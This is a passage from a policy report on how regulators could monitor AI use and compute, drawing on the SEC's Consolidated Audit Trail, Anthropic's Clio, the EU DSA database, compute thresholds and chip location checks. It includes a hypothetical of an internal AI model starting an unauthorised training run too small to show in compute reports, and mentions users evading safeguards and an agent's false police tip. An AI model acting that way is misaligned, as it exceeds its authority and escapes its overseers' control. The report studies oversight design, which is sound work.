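Regulators can still follow one person's trading. Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information in CAT Reporting* explains that brokers must still report a transformed version of each customer's social security or taxpayer number. An isolated system then transforms this value again into a customer code. If someone trades through three brokers, all their orders carry the same code, but no name. The method works less well for foreigners, who may give different brokers different identity documents and end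 up with several codes.

Regulators have to send the broker a blue-sheet request to learn the name behind a code. Firms have ten business days to answer, so identifying a suspect can take longer than collecting, correcting and linking the suspect's orders. The audit trail was supposed to replace blue sheets, but regulators have another reason to keep using them now that customer details have been removed from the trail. In *It's Time for the SEC to Take Direct Control of the CAT*, SIFMA complains that firms now report the same trades twice and proposes a secure system for requesting only names.

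The American Securities Association wants to abolish the customer codes too. In July 2026 it cited a report by the SEC's inspector general about a staff member who had opened an enforcement file from home without authorisation and let her adult son look at it. The son posted a screenshot on X. The file came from a different database, as InvestmentNews' *Sensitive-data lapse at SEC intensifies calls to strip CAT of retail investor* (2026) reports, so the case does not show that the audit trail is insecure. It does show that encryption cannot stop a leak that begins with an employee who can log in, and the audit trail must be able to serve at least 3,000 users at once.

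SIFMA understands that regulators can download large parts of the record to their own systems, and it is also concerned that a hacker could attack any of those systems. It wants regulators to analyse the data inside one secure workspace, as the SEC proposed in 2020. Outsiders cannot easily judge the risk, because the security practices are confidential.

The record covers everyone who trades, including people not suspected of anything. Critics say that searching it without a warrant violates the Fourth Amendment's protection against unreasonable searches, an objection that better security would not answer. A class action in Texas also disputes the SEC's authority to require the system.

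The law already lets the SEC demand brokers' records, so the audit trail mainly makes an existing power easier to use. The change is still important, because an investigator who once had to ask a particular broker about particular trades can now search everybody's orders without telling anyone outside the regulator. The SEC has asked the public how to stop an official from monitoring someone out of "personal, competitive, or political animus". The customer codes slow such monitoring, since an official must still connect a code to a person, but they also let the official follow that person's trading across all brokers.

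### The SEC's plan to take over

On 20 November 2026 the SEC proposed to abolish the 2012 rule and run the audit trail itself. Brokers and exchanges would send substantially the same data directly to the SEC or a contractor, and Congress would fund the system through the SEC's budget. Firms would also have to keep most of their clocks within 50 milliseconds of federal standard time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Two firms' clocks could then differ by up to 100 milliseconds. A fast trading program can send many orders in that time, so the record could show some events in the wrong order. Comments are due by 25 January 2027.

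The proposal has unusually broad support. SIFMA, FINRA, Citadel, Nasdaq and Cboe had asked for funding through Congress. Randall reports that even the American Securities Association welcomed the plan, although its president, Chris Iacovella, had called the system a "honeypot of sensitive investor information" that exposed Americans to warrantless surveillance. Direct control by a federal agency does not reduce that surveillance, but it lets Congress ask each year what the system is for and cut its funding.

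Funding the record from the SEC's budget may not do much to change who pays. The law requires the SEC to recover its budget through fees on exchanges and FINRA, which charge their members, who charge their customers. Investors would probably still pay most of the bill. The main improvement is that the SEC, which decides what to collect, would have to justify the cost.

An AI regulator that wanted an equally complete record would need a log of every prompt that people type into a model. A share order contains little more than a company's name, a price and a quantity, whereas a prompt may describe an illness, a divorce or a crime. Replacing names with codes would protect AI users much less than it protects investors, because what people write in prompts often reveals who they are. Before anyone starts collecting prompts, lawmakers would therefore need to settle who pays for the log and when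 officials need a warrant to search it. The US was still arguing about both questions more than two years after it finished its record of share orders. Depending on the answers, an AI regulator might decide to ask for summaries instead.

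## Reporting how AI models are used

AI companies already hold the records needed to produce such summaries. They count the text that goes into and out of their models because they charge for it, and they screen conversations for abuse. Some also use AI to summarise conversations so that no employee has to read them. A regulator could receive simple counts within minutes, but picking out a handful of dangerous conversations among a billion is much harder. The closest existing feed from technology firms is an EU database of content moderation decisions, which has problems with late and contradictory reports.

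### What providers already record

The provider (the company that runs a model) counts the tokens in each request and answer. A token is a short piece of text, often a word or part of one. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) rates twenty ways of governing AI models while people use them, based on documentation from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google's Vertex AI and Amazon's Bedrock. Six are monitoring methods, and four of those exist in products.

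| What the provider would record | In products by May 2026? | What a regulator would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens per request | Yes, at all four | How much people use a model, but not why |
| Tokens spent on reasoning, and text reused from memory | Yes, at all four | How much work the model did before answering |
| Customer account and history of requests | Yes, at all four, in varying detail | Who holds the account |
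| Region that handled the request | Partly, at three | Where the provider sent the request, but not which machine ran it |
| Type of work, judged from which parts of the model were active | No | Roughly what the model was doing |
| Energy and cost per request | No | How much electricity a task took |

One gap in reporting is the type of work that models do. Many large models contain sections called "experts", only a few of which are active for any one request. Regulators might be able to tell from a log of the active experts whether a model was writing code or recalling facts, without anyone storing the conversation. The models generate this information internally, but no provider passes it on. Ansari thinks providers could do so within two or three years if a regulator required it.

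Providers also keep some records of what agents do. Google attaches a cryptographic signature to a model's tool calls, and Anthropic attaches one to the reasoning that leads to them, so that they can detect later tampering. All four providers filter harmful content, but in different ways. OpenAI offers customers a separate checking service, Google lets them adjust the filters for four categories of harm, Amazon sells a configurable filter, and Anthropic applies its own rules on its servers. A regulator that asked only for the number of flagged requests therefore could not compare the four providers' answers.

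AI companies do not keep records of content for long. OpenAI normally keeps its abuse-monitoring logs for 30 days, and Google keeps its logs for 90 days, or 60 for some advanced models, according to its documents. Anthropic took at least 65 days to notice the false tip to Philadelphia police. If a customer's agent sent a similar tip and no one noticed for as long, a log kept for 30 days would be gone.

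Ansari found that 15 of the 20 methods rest on technology already in commercial use. That rating covers only whether the technology exists and assumes the provider cooperates. None of the 20 works adequately against a state that runs its own models and wants to hide its activity. Even with an ordinary company, a regulator would have to trust the figures. Special hardware can prove which model handled a request, but no provider yet offers this with its service. Mathematical proofs could do the same, but they are still far too slow and expensive for the largest models.

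### Summarising conversations without reading them

Token counts reveal nothing about what people ask for. Anthropic built a system to find out, which Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, described in December 2024. The company now calls it Anthropic Insights. Suppose a tenant asks Claude for help with a letter to her landlord about damp that has made her son's asthma worse. The system works like this:

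1. A model reads the conversation and answers set questions about it, such as what the user wants. It has instructions to leave out private details, so its answer might be "write a complaint about housing conditions".
2. Another model converts each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. An algorithm then groups answers with similar numbers, which puts the tenant's request with other complaints to landlords.
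3. The system discards any group with too few accounts or conversations.
4. A model looks at a sample from each remaining group and writes a title and a short summary, again without private details.
5. Another model checks the summaries and removes any group that still reveals something private.
6. The system arranges the groups in levels, so that an analyst can start at "writing" and work down to letters to landlords.

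Tamkin and colleagues tested this on 19,476 invented conversations whose topics they knew. The system put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Summarising 100,000 conversations cost $48.81. At that price, summarising a billion conversations a day would cost a provider about $490,000 daily, or $178 million a year. A daily sample of a million would cost less than $500.

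A sample can show how many people use AI to write code, but it is nearly useless for detecting rare dangers. If 100 conversations in a billion are dangerous, a daily random sample of a million will contain one about every ten days. The system will then discard that conversation, because it removes small groups to protect users' privacy and cannot make an exception for a lone attacker.

The system is better at finding coordinated misuse. Anthropic used it to discover a network of automated accounts producing spam to manipulate search engines, and banned the accounts. Nobody would have noticed the scheme from one conversation, but many similar conversations formed a visible group.

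Several other providers have since built comparable tools and used them to study education, health and the economy. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot that let outside researchers at Stanford, Oxford and METR choose the questions. Each group studied about 250,000 conversations from April and May. The Stanford group found that in more than half of the conversations it studied, people handed over consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo. Earlier research had suggested that people mostly kept such work for themselves.

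The pilot was slow. The partnerships began in February, and Anthropic published the first results in August. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), each research team first tested its questions on a public collection of AI conversations. Anthropic's lawyers and privacy staff then reviewed the questions, the company ran them on its own servers, and employees checked every group in the results before handing the results over. The researchers had about 60 days to analyze them.

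Even with this care, the wording of a question could distort the results. Anthropic withheld all the results for one of the Oxford group's questions because it strongly suspected that the wording had produced misleading groups. If researchers ask a model what went wrong in each conversation, it will find a fault, however trivial, in all of them. Anthropic also warns that the summaries sometimes "assume the worst" about safety. A regulator who saw an alarming category could not read the conversations to check whether it was accurate.

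### How far the privacy safeguards go

Before releasing the pilot's data, Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify users from it. In two weeks they identified nobody. They did link one group of conversations to a popular open-source software project, because the summary had kept some of the project's distinctive wording. Anthropic said this exposed no person or organisation, but it plans to raise the minimum group size substantially.

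A failed attack does not prove that a system is secure. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested a local copy of Clio with invented medical conversations and found that several layers of informal protection can all fail at once. They concluded that only formal guarantees would be sufficient. Anthropic considers such an attack possible but too difficult to be worth the effort.

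The best-known formal guarantee is differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can change a published result, usually by adding random noise. Suppose 40,000 people used a model for tax advice yesterday, and each counts once. With a fairly strict setting, the noise would change the total by about ten on average. The regulator would lose almost no accuracy, and nobody could tell from the total whether a particular person was in it.

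Privacy is harder to guarantee for written summaries than for numbers, because there is no way to add a little noise to a sentence. Tamkin and colleagues said they relied on layers of safeguards and testing for this reason. A regulator that wants firm privacy guarantees should therefore ask for numbers wherever they are sufficient.

### A million false alerts

A regulator worried about catastrophes may want reports on individual conversations, but reporting these is difficult because dangerous conversations are very rare.

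Suppose people have a billion conversations with AI models every day, and 100 of them are dangerous, for example because somebody is getting real help with a biological weapon. An automatic detector catches 90% of the dangerous conversations and wrongly flags only 0.1% of the harmless ones. Because nearly all the conversations are harmless, the detector produces about a million false alerts and 90 correct ones, so only about one alert in 11,000 is correct.

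The provider could then run a second, independent check with the same error rates on everything the detector flagged.

| | After one check | After two checks |
|---|---|---|
| False alerts a day | About 1,000,000 | About 1,000 |
| Dangerous conversations found | 90 | 81 |
| Dangerous conversations missed | 10 | 19 |
| Share of alerts that are real | 1 in 11,000 | 1 in 13 |

If each alert takes an analyst half an hour, one person can handle 16 in an eight-hour day. Reviewing the alerts from a single check would take more than 62,000 analysts. A second check would reduce that to 68, or about 95 to cover weekends. That is close to the 100 staff that the chairs of the EU code's safety chapter wanted for the AI Office's whole safety unit. A large agency could manage this, but it would need a good reason to use so many staff this way.

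The improvement also depends on the second check being independent of the first. Two detectors trained on similar data will probably flag the same harmless conversations, such as a novelist's poisoning scene or a security engineer's questions about malware. If the second detector repeats 10% of the first one's false alarms, 100,000 remain. Both detectors may also miss the same dangerous conversations, especially if the user knows how to disguise a request.

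Success in ordinary content moderation is a poor guide here, because rule-breaking is much more common there. If 10% of a million posts broke a platform's rules, the same detector would correctly flag 90,000 and wrongly flag 900, so about 99% of its alerts would be right.

Unlike a regulator, a provider can look at an account's whole history. Someone planning an attack may ask several suspicious questions over a week, which together are stronger evidence than any single conversation. It therefore makes sense for the provider to investigate first and report only what it confirms. If its investigators made no mistakes, the regulator in the example would receive 81 reports a day instead of 1,081. Each report would then resemble an incident report and would again depend on the company's judgement.

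### The EU's database of moderation decisions

The Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 EU law on online services, created a real feed on a similar scale. When a platform removes a post, hides a product listing or suspends an account, it must send the affected user a statement of reasons. According to *Record Sufficiency* (2026), the statement must include the restriction, the facts behind it, the legal or contractual ground, any use of automated tools and the user's options for redress. Platforms send the same information, without personal data, to a public database that the European Commission launched in September 2023.

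In September 2026 the front page of the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.8 billion statements from 367 platforms over 180 days, or about 21 million a day. Platforms had made 43% of the decisions entirely by computer. A few online marketplaces supply most of the statements. Google Shopping alone reports hundreds of millions of removed product listings a month, according to an independent site also called *DSA Transparency Database*.

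The Commission describes the database as a way to follow decisions "in almost real-time". The law requires platforms to report "without undue delay" but sets no deadline in hours or days. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) examines 630 million statements that eight large social media platforms submitted about the second half of 2025. It also compares the database with the summary reports that the platforms must publish, which should describe the same decisions. The table shows decisions that platforms took on their own initiative to enforce their terms of service.

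| Platform | Typical delay | Decisions in the database | Decisions in the platform's report |
|---|---|---|---|
| LinkedIn | Almost none | 0.15 million | 4.01 million |
| Snapchat | Almost none | 0.69 million | 19.79 million |
| Pinterest | Almost none | 168.57 million | 184.34 million |
| YouTube, without advertising | About 1 day | 0.17 million | 29.95 million |
| TikTok | 17.6 days | 169.18 million | 258.69 million |
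| X | 30.9 days | None | 20.87 million |

TikTok sent nothing on 36 days, and X sent nothing on 52. LinkedIn and Snapchat were among the quickest to report, but each counted more than 25 times as many of these decisions in its own report as it sent to the database. The two counts were much closer for Facebook and Instagram.

Some platforms may have classified the same decisions differently in the database and in their own reports. Snapchat attributed 1.76 million decisions in the database to notices from people reporting illegal content, but 2,961 in its own report. X marked nearly all its decisions as made without automation, although it made many of them almost instantly. Facebook and Instagram reported heavy use of automation in their summaries but marked none of their database entries as fully automated.

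The Commission had tried to prevent such problems by requiring standard templates for the summary reports from July 2025 and adjusting the database to match. The platforms still counted differently. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents. It also reported that its automatic moderation of users' content found only 0.15% of what it should have found, against 99.96% for advertisements. Either the first system hardly works or YouTube calculated the two figures in different ways, and readers cannot tell which from the report alone.

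The database's design is partly to blame. *Automated Transparency* (2024) found that the database left platforms a lot of discretion over what they disclosed. Researchers have also pointed out that it lacked a proper way to record some actions against accounts. More than 75% of the statements from Facebook and Instagram gave the type of content as "other", and all of those concerned accounts. An AI regulator would need to test its categories on real cases before collecting billions of entries, because a flawed category produces bad data from the first day onward.

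Papaevangelou and Votta (2025), in *Trading nuance for scale*, analysed 439 million statements from the database's first months. They found that platforms applied 99% of their decisions across the whole EU and the neighbouring countries that follow its market rules, and that automated decisions tended to be faster. But platforms do not have to record the language of the content, so the researchers could not tell whether moderation worked worse in smaller languages. Groesch, Birrer and colleagues (2025), in *Big data, small answers*, concluded that the database falls short of its three legal aims of transparency, scrutiny of platforms' decisions and monitoring the spread of illegal content.

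Outsiders found most of these faults because anyone can download the data. If AI usage reports were confidential, only the regulator could find such faults, and it would need enough analysts to look for them.

It is less clear what the Commission itself does with the statements. Jahangir (2025), in *What We Don't Know About DSA Enforcement*, wrote that surprisingly little was known about how it investigates large platforms. *The Role of Requests for Information in Governing Digital Platforms* (2025) likewise found few public documents on the methods and sources of its investigations. In December 2025, after a two-year case, the Commission imposed its first fine under the law, €120 million on X, for breaching transparency duties. One ground was that X sold blue checkmarks without verifying the buyers, according to the law firm Loyens & Loeff's *The Commission takes the lead*. Another was that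 X failed to maintain a working archive of advertisements, as Alaphilippe (2026) explains in *The DSA Showed Teeth Against X*. Investigators could see both problems on X's own site without analysing statements of reasons.

Public evidence suggests that the database has helped researchers more than it has helped enforcement, though the Commission may use it in ways it does not publish.

### Counts, alerts or queries

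A regulator could ask AI companies for regular counts of use, for alerts about particular conversations, or for answers to queries that the companies run on their own systems.

| | Counts | Alerts | Queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the regulator receives | Requests, tokens, accounts and refusals by country and industry | Conversations that a detector or investigator considers dangerous | Totals and summaries that answer a specific question |
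| Likely speed | Minutes or hours | Minutes if automatic, longer with an investigation | Daily for routine questions, weeks or months for new ones |
| Risk to privacy | Low | High | Low to moderate |
| Main weakness | Little information about purpose | False alarms and missed cases | Dependence on the provider's sample, model and wording |

Counts are the easiest data to start with because companies already need most of them for billing. A sudden rise in refused requests about dangerous chemicals would be a good reason for a regulator to call the company, even though the count alone would not show the cause. Counts would also provide the usage totals that Stein and colleagues wanted for comparing incident rates.

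The regulator would first have to define each item precisely. Suppose a user tells an agent to plan a business trip, and the agent calls the model 300 times while it compares flights and hotels. One company might report one request and another 300. Judging by the DSA database, companies probably won't resolve such differences themselves, so the regulator should compare their figures early and ask about any that look odd.

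Alerts offer the most direct warning, but a company that must report everything its detector finds has an incentive to make the detector less sensitive, which would reduce its work and embarrassment. Stein and colleagues had the same worry about reports of misuse. The regulator could discourage companies from weakening their detectors by sending its own test conversations and checking whether they are caught. It would need to do so regularly, because companies often change their models and filters.

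Queries are the most flexible option, and Anthropic's pilot is a working example. A regulator that noticed a rise in chemistry refusals could ask what kinds of tasks led to them without the conversations leaving the company. Questions that the company and the regulator had already tested could run every night. A new question in an emergency would be riskier, because there would be no time to test whether its wording led the model to give wrong answers.

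A regulator would also need more than the pilot's researchers received. Anthropic altered or removed between 1.8% and 3.3% of the groups in each study because those groups described how users had got around its safeguards. This was sensible for data it planned to publish, but a safety regulator would most want to see these groups. Anthropic also chose the sample, supplied the model that answered the questions and made the final decision on what to share. A law could require companies to give the regulator full results and let inspectors check the system, including by running their own invented conversations through it.

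These designs work better together. Counts can show when something has changed, a query can narrow down the reason, and the provider can then investigate the accounts involved and report what it confirms. A constant stream of unchecked alerts adds little and intrudes the most on privacy.

### Objections from users, companies and civil liberties

People may stop asking AI models for help with private matters if they think officials are listening. Ansari compares monitoring individual requests to communications surveillance, and notes that it is unsettled how much of this monitoring privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation allow. Reporting only counts and summaries that cover large groups of users mostly avoids the problem. The provider's computers already process every conversation, so a query that runs there and returns only totals adds little risk for users.

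That reply does not work for alerts. In the illustrative example, even with two checks, the government would receive about 1,000 harmless conversations a day. If the provider investigated first, most of them would stay inside the company, but an employee would have to read them.

Companies object that usage figures are commercially valuable. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledged that competition discourages providers from releasing the figures, because they can reveal who a company's customers are. A summary of a small group of conversations might also expose a customer's plans for a new product. Anthropic's privacy rules treat such exposure as a harm even if the summary names no individual.

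If companies report usage privately to the regulator, delaying publication would protect them better than the usual approach of publishing only industry totals. Very few companies run frontier models, and if a total covers two of them, each can subtract its own figure to learn the other's. A delay helps because last year's customer numbers are less useful to a competitor than last week's. Anthropic has published the pilot's results voluntarily, so at least some usage data is not too sensitive to share.

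The concern about state surveillance is harder to answer. An official could ask how many people in a certain city are discussing a strike, an asylum claim or an abortion. The answer would name nobody, but the police could still use it to decide where to look. Lawmakers could limit queries to a published list of safety topics, set a high minimum group size, keep a public log of every query and require a court order for anything about an individual. But a later government would inherit the system and could remove those limits, as it could with the Consolidated Audit Trail.

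Keeping the data with the provider gives some protection, because officials cannot search data they do not hold. To obtain more than totals, they would have to order the company to change its system, and the company could challenge that order in court. This is a good argument for using queries rather than a central government database of conversations. The argument is weaker in countries where courts rarely rule against the government, or where a company depends on the government's goodwill.

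### What providers cannot see

All three designs rely on a provider that can observe its users. Open-weight models may have no such provider, because people can run them on their own computers. Ansari also points out that users can train these models further, which can remove their built-in safeguards. Some networks split a single request among computers in several countries, so no single operator sees all of it.

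Many people use open-weight models through cloud companies, which have records of that use. This supports Matias and Zhang's argument that reporting should cover the whole supply chain. But the people with the most to hide are the most likely to run a model at home, so the data would be better for ordinary use than for deliberate misuse.

Some business customers have contracts that bar the provider from keeping their conversations. OpenAI offers these zero-retention terms to customers it approves, along with another option that keeps customers' content out of its abuse-monitoring logs. Banks, hospitals and law firms have good reasons to want this. The provider still counts tokens for billing and could in principle check each request as it passes through, but it cannot go back to the text if a problem emerges later.

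Summaries leave out even more. Clio's 2024 study and the 2026 pilot excluded all business accounts and everyone who connects to Claude through Anthropic's programming interface. Software companies use that interface to build their own agents, so the published summaries mainly cover individuals using Anthropic's own products. A regulator relying on them would see many students and programmers but very few automated business systems.

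Resellers create another gap. A company may build a medical app on a model that it buys through Amazon or Google, and sell it to a million patients. The model's provider may see one large customer. Only the app company knows how many people use the app, and it may buy from several providers and switch between them during the day. As with incidents, several companies could count the same conversation, or each could assume that another had reported it. Someone could also spread a dangerous project over several services so that no single provider saw enough of it to raise an alert.

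Banks face a similar problem with customers who act for somebody else, and the law requires them to identify the real client. It could require AI resellers to do the same for their largest customers, or at least to report how many users each account serves. Demanding identity documents from everyone who uses a shop's chatbot would be excessive, so small and anonymous uses would remain hard to see.

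Reports on customers would also have missed two of the best-known incidents of 2026, the Hugging Face breach and the false police tip, because both came from models that developers were running themselves.

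## Reporting computing power and use inside AI companies

Outsiders can see little of what a developer does with its own models. But training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips, so a regulator could at least measure the computing power involved. The US began collecting such figures in 2024 but stopped a year later, and the EU now requires a notice for each very large model. Laws require companies to disclose much less about how they use their models internally.

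### The US attempt

In October 2023 President Biden's Executive Order 14110 told the Commerce Department to require reports from companies that were training very large models or owned very large groups of chips. Commerce surveyed the companies it knew of in January 2024. In September it proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024), under which companies would have reported:

- any training run that used more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations
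- any cluster of connected chips that could in theory perform more than 10<sup>20</sup> operations a second

Companies would have sent notices in January, April, July and October, covering the past quarter and their plans for the next six months. Commerce would then have asked about security, ownership of the model's weights and the results of safety tests, and companies would have had 30 days to answer. The department expected the rule to cover at most 15 companies and take them 5,000 hours a year in total, or about two months of one employee's time at each of 15 companies.

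The rule rested on the Defense Production Act, which lets the president collect information about industries that matter to national defence. Commerce therefore had to justify questions about safety partly by the armed forces' need for reliable AI. ARI noted that using this law caused some controversy. Omaar (2024) also criticised the rule's thresholds in *Comments to the Bureau of Industry and Security on Proposed Rule*, written on behalf of the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank.

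President Trump revoked the executive order on 20 January 2025, which immediately halted its reporting requirements, according to Bloomberg Government's *Biden’s Sweeping AI Order Scrapped by Trump in Regulatory Reset* (2025). Three days later he told his advisers to look for actions taken under the old order that conflicted with his own policy (National Law Review, *The Impact of AI Executive Order’s Revocation Remains Uncertain*). Commerce never finalised the rule. AGORA, a database of AI laws, still lists it as a proposal in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024).

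### What companies must report now

The EU imposes the clearest duty to report compute. Its AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a tenth of the US threshold. Under Article 52, the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting that condition or of learning that it will. Developers plan their use of chips well in advance, so the Commission asks them in its guidelines to estimate the total training compute before the main training run begins. They must also record how much compute they used and show the AI Office that record on request. The Act does not require regular updates during training or a list of the company's clusters.

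California and New York use a threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations to decide which developers their laws cover, but neither state requires developers to report each training run. From January 2027, large developers in New York must register with the state before they build or operate a frontier model there, and renew the registration every two years. Kwon and Casper point out that the state will learn who the developers are, but not which models they run internally. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, uses the same 10<sup>26</sup> threshold to decide who has certain safety duties.

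### A training run can end before the report arrives

Suppose a developer trains a model on 100,000 chips, each capable of 10<sup>15</sup> operations a second, roughly the speed of Nvidia's H100. Chips spend some of their time waiting for data, so only about 40% of this capacity does useful work:

100,000 × 10<sup>15</sup> × 0.4 = 4 × 10<sup>19</sup> operations a second

10<sup>26</sup> ÷ (4 × 10<sup>19</sup>) = 2.5 million seconds, or about 29 days

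The run would pass the EU's threshold in less than three days.

Suppose this run started on 20 April and ended on 19 May. Under the Commerce proposal, if the company had planned the run by 15 April, it would have reported it in its notice that day. Even if Commerce had sent its questions the same day, the answers would not have been due until 15 May, four days before the run ended. If the company had decided on the run after sending its April notice, Commerce would first have heard of it on 15 July, eight weeks after it ended.

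Such late decisions are probably rare for the largest runs, because companies have to reserve chips and electricity months ahead. According to *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026), some runs also last three months or more, so a quarterly reporting date would usually fall within them. But 29-day runs are possible, and faster chips will make runs shorter.

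The table shows how much reporting more often would help if a company started a 29-day run on a random day without announcing it. The table assumes that each report arrives as soon as its period ends.

| Frequency | Average wait after the run starts | Longest wait | Chance of a report before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quarterly | 46 days | 91 days | 32% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 30 days | 97% |
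| Weekly | 3.5 days | 7 days | 100% |
| Live | Minutes | Minutes | 100% |

Monthly reports would catch nearly all such runs, though sometimes only in their last days. Weekly reports would leave the regulator at least three weeks to respond. A live feed would add only a few days to that, which matters little if the regulator needs a month to read the data.

A live feed would be more useful for enforcing a limit. Chan and colleagues suggest that governments prepare tools to verify agreements that slow AI progress, and ways to pause particular research work in data centres. According to *The window for action may close* (Stan, 2026), OpenAI had paused training of its most capable models by late September. A feed from its data centres could have helped a regulator check that the pause was real and notice when training resumed.

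For ordinary oversight, a notice before training starts, updated whenever the plan changes substantially, is better than a live feed. The regulator would learn of a planned run before it used any compute, and the system would cost far less. The EU's rule comes close to this, although it relies on the developer to make an honest estimate.

ARI points out that better algorithms let developers reach the same level of ability with less compute, so a fixed compute threshold for reporting misses increasingly capable models. More frequent filing cannot fix this. ARI proposes that the regulator review the threshold regularly and eventually define frontier models by what they can do. A definition based on capability would cover the right models for longer, but the duty to report could not begin until somebody had tested them.

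### Reports from cloud providers

A regulator that relies on developers alone will miss those that don't report. Many developers rent their chips from cloud companies, which could also report how much computing power those developers use. In 2023 Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed that the US government require cloud companies to verify the identity of customers who use very large amounts of compute, as banks must under "know your customer" rules. Cloud companies would keep records and report high-risk customers to the government, which would adjust the compute threshold for these checks as the technology changed. Egan and Heim argued that this would be more precise than banning chip sales, because a cloud company can limit a customer's compute or cut off access at any time.

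The Commerce proposal would have required cloud companies to report their large clusters but not to name the customers using them. In January 2024 the department separately proposed requiring US cloud companies to verify the identities of foreign customers and to report when one trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks.

A cloud company knows how many chips a customer rents and for how long, but may not know what the customer does with them. If a customer rented 20,000 of the chips in the earlier example for 100 days, they would perform about 1.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> operations at full speed, or about 0.7 × 10<sup>26</sup> at 40% of full speed. The cloud company therefore cannot tell from the bill alone whether the customer crossed the US threshold, or whether it was training a model rather than serving millions of users. A customer could also split the work between several cloud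 companies.

These checks would therefore be most useful for finding developers the regulator didn't know about. They would add less for a company such as Google, which trains models in its own data centres, because the developer and the cloud provider are the same company.

### Chips that report their location

Chips could also help a regulator check how much computing power a company has and where it is. The main method under discussion measures how long a chip takes to answer a message. A trusted server sends the chip a random number, which the chip signs with a secret key and sends back. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If the answer returns in 10 milliseconds, the round trip was at most 2,000 kilometres, so the chip is no more than 1,000 kilometres from the server. Someone can delay the answer to make a chip seem farther away, but can't make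 it seem closer.

Nvidia announced optional software in December 2025 that lets data-centre operators monitor their chips, including their location. The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in Congress that year, would require location checks for advanced chips that need an export licence. The technology is therefore usable, but a voluntary tool will do little to find chips whose owners want to hide them.

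Smuggling is the main reason for wanting these checks. The US restricts sales of advanced AI chips to China. In 2025 Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist, writing for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips to China in 2024, with a middle estimate of 140,000. The total is very uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. In December 2025 US prosecutors described one network that had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips. A single company with 140,000 chips like those in the earlier example could complete a run of 10<sup>26</sup> operations in about three weeks without reporting it, though the smuggled chips probably went to many buyers.

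Nvidia has argued that building remote controls into chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way to attack them. This is a strong objection to a remote "kill switch" but a weaker one to a location check, which only requires the chip to send a signed reply. Foreign customers may still distrust a chip that reports to an American server. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia to explain alleged security risks in a chip made for their market. An owner can also disconnect a chip or try to extract its key. Regulators would have reason to investigate a chip that stops responding, but some of these chips will have broken.

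A location check shows where a chip is but not what it is computing. The advocacy essay *Keep the Future Human* proposes hardware that would also report how much computation it performs, eventually to an international agency. This would give regulators the live data they lack, but the chips would need secure counters, and countries would have to trust the agency. A simpler first step is to keep better records of who buys chips. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, recommends in *How Should the US Prepare for Increasingly Automated AI R&D* that the Commerce Department keep track of sales of US chips.

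### Internal use leaves no outside trace

Even a perfect count of training compute would leave out much of what happens after training. Developers use finished models to write code, run experiments and build the next model. Kwon and Casper explain that these internal versions often have fewer safeguards and more access than the ones customers use. Employees may run "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and let them change the company's code or start training runs. Alan Chan and a co-author, Sam Manning, told Fortune that in many cases "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino, 2026, *'We can't trust them completely'*).

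Suppose such a model starts an unauthorised training run on 500 chips for two days. At the same speed and utilisation as before, the run would use about 3.5 × 10<sup>22</sup> operations, less than a two-thousandth of the US threshold, so it would not appear in any compute report. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) therefore recommends that developers build tools to detect agents that seriously misuse compute, and quickly tell their governments about potentially catastrophic risks. Developers are well placed to do this because they already keep records of which jobs run on their chips.

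California's SB 53 requires large developers to send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summary is due every three months, unless the developer sets another reasonable schedule. New York's law has a similar requirement. Kwon and Casper identify several weaknesses in these laws:

- Developers must review their risk assessments before using a model "extensively" inside the company, but neither law defines the word.
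- The state receives a summary without the test results behind it, and has no independent way to check it.
- The developer largely decides which changes to a model are big enough to disclose.

The third weakness matters because internal models change constantly. A company might assess a model in January, then spend February training it on the company's own code and giving it new tools. By March the model might be able to do far more than the January assessment described, even if no single change seemed important. Customers usually want a stable product, so the company has to wait some time between public releases, but employees can use a new version the day it is ready.

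EU law may cover more internal models than the Hugging Face case suggested. Its duties begin only when a company places a model on the market. But Kwon and Casper point to a passage in the Act's preamble under which a model counts as placed on the market once its developer builds it into an AI system and puts that system into service. Since the Act allows a company to put a system into service for its own use, an internal coding agent could qualify. Nobody has tested this reading in court. Even if it is right, a prototype that the company only tests may fall outside the law.

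A regulator may also be unable to use its power to demand information. Under the Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in 2025, officials could ask for a developer's code, training data and weights. But they would have to know which company to ask, and they would have no reason to ask about a model that never leaves the company. As one solution, Kwon and Casper discuss requiring companies to report once a model's internal use passes a set amount of total compute. Regulators could check this more easily than whether a model is used "extensively", but the rule would also cover harmless uses that need a lot of compute.

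### Disclosures on research automation

The most detailed proposals concern the use of AI to develop better AI. ARI's August 2026 blueprint would require developers to disclose each quarter how far they have automated their research, and to report a material change within four business days of discovering it. These rules are based on US securities law, under which companies file quarterly accounts and report major events separately. They would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model using more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations and spent at least $100 million on training in the past year.

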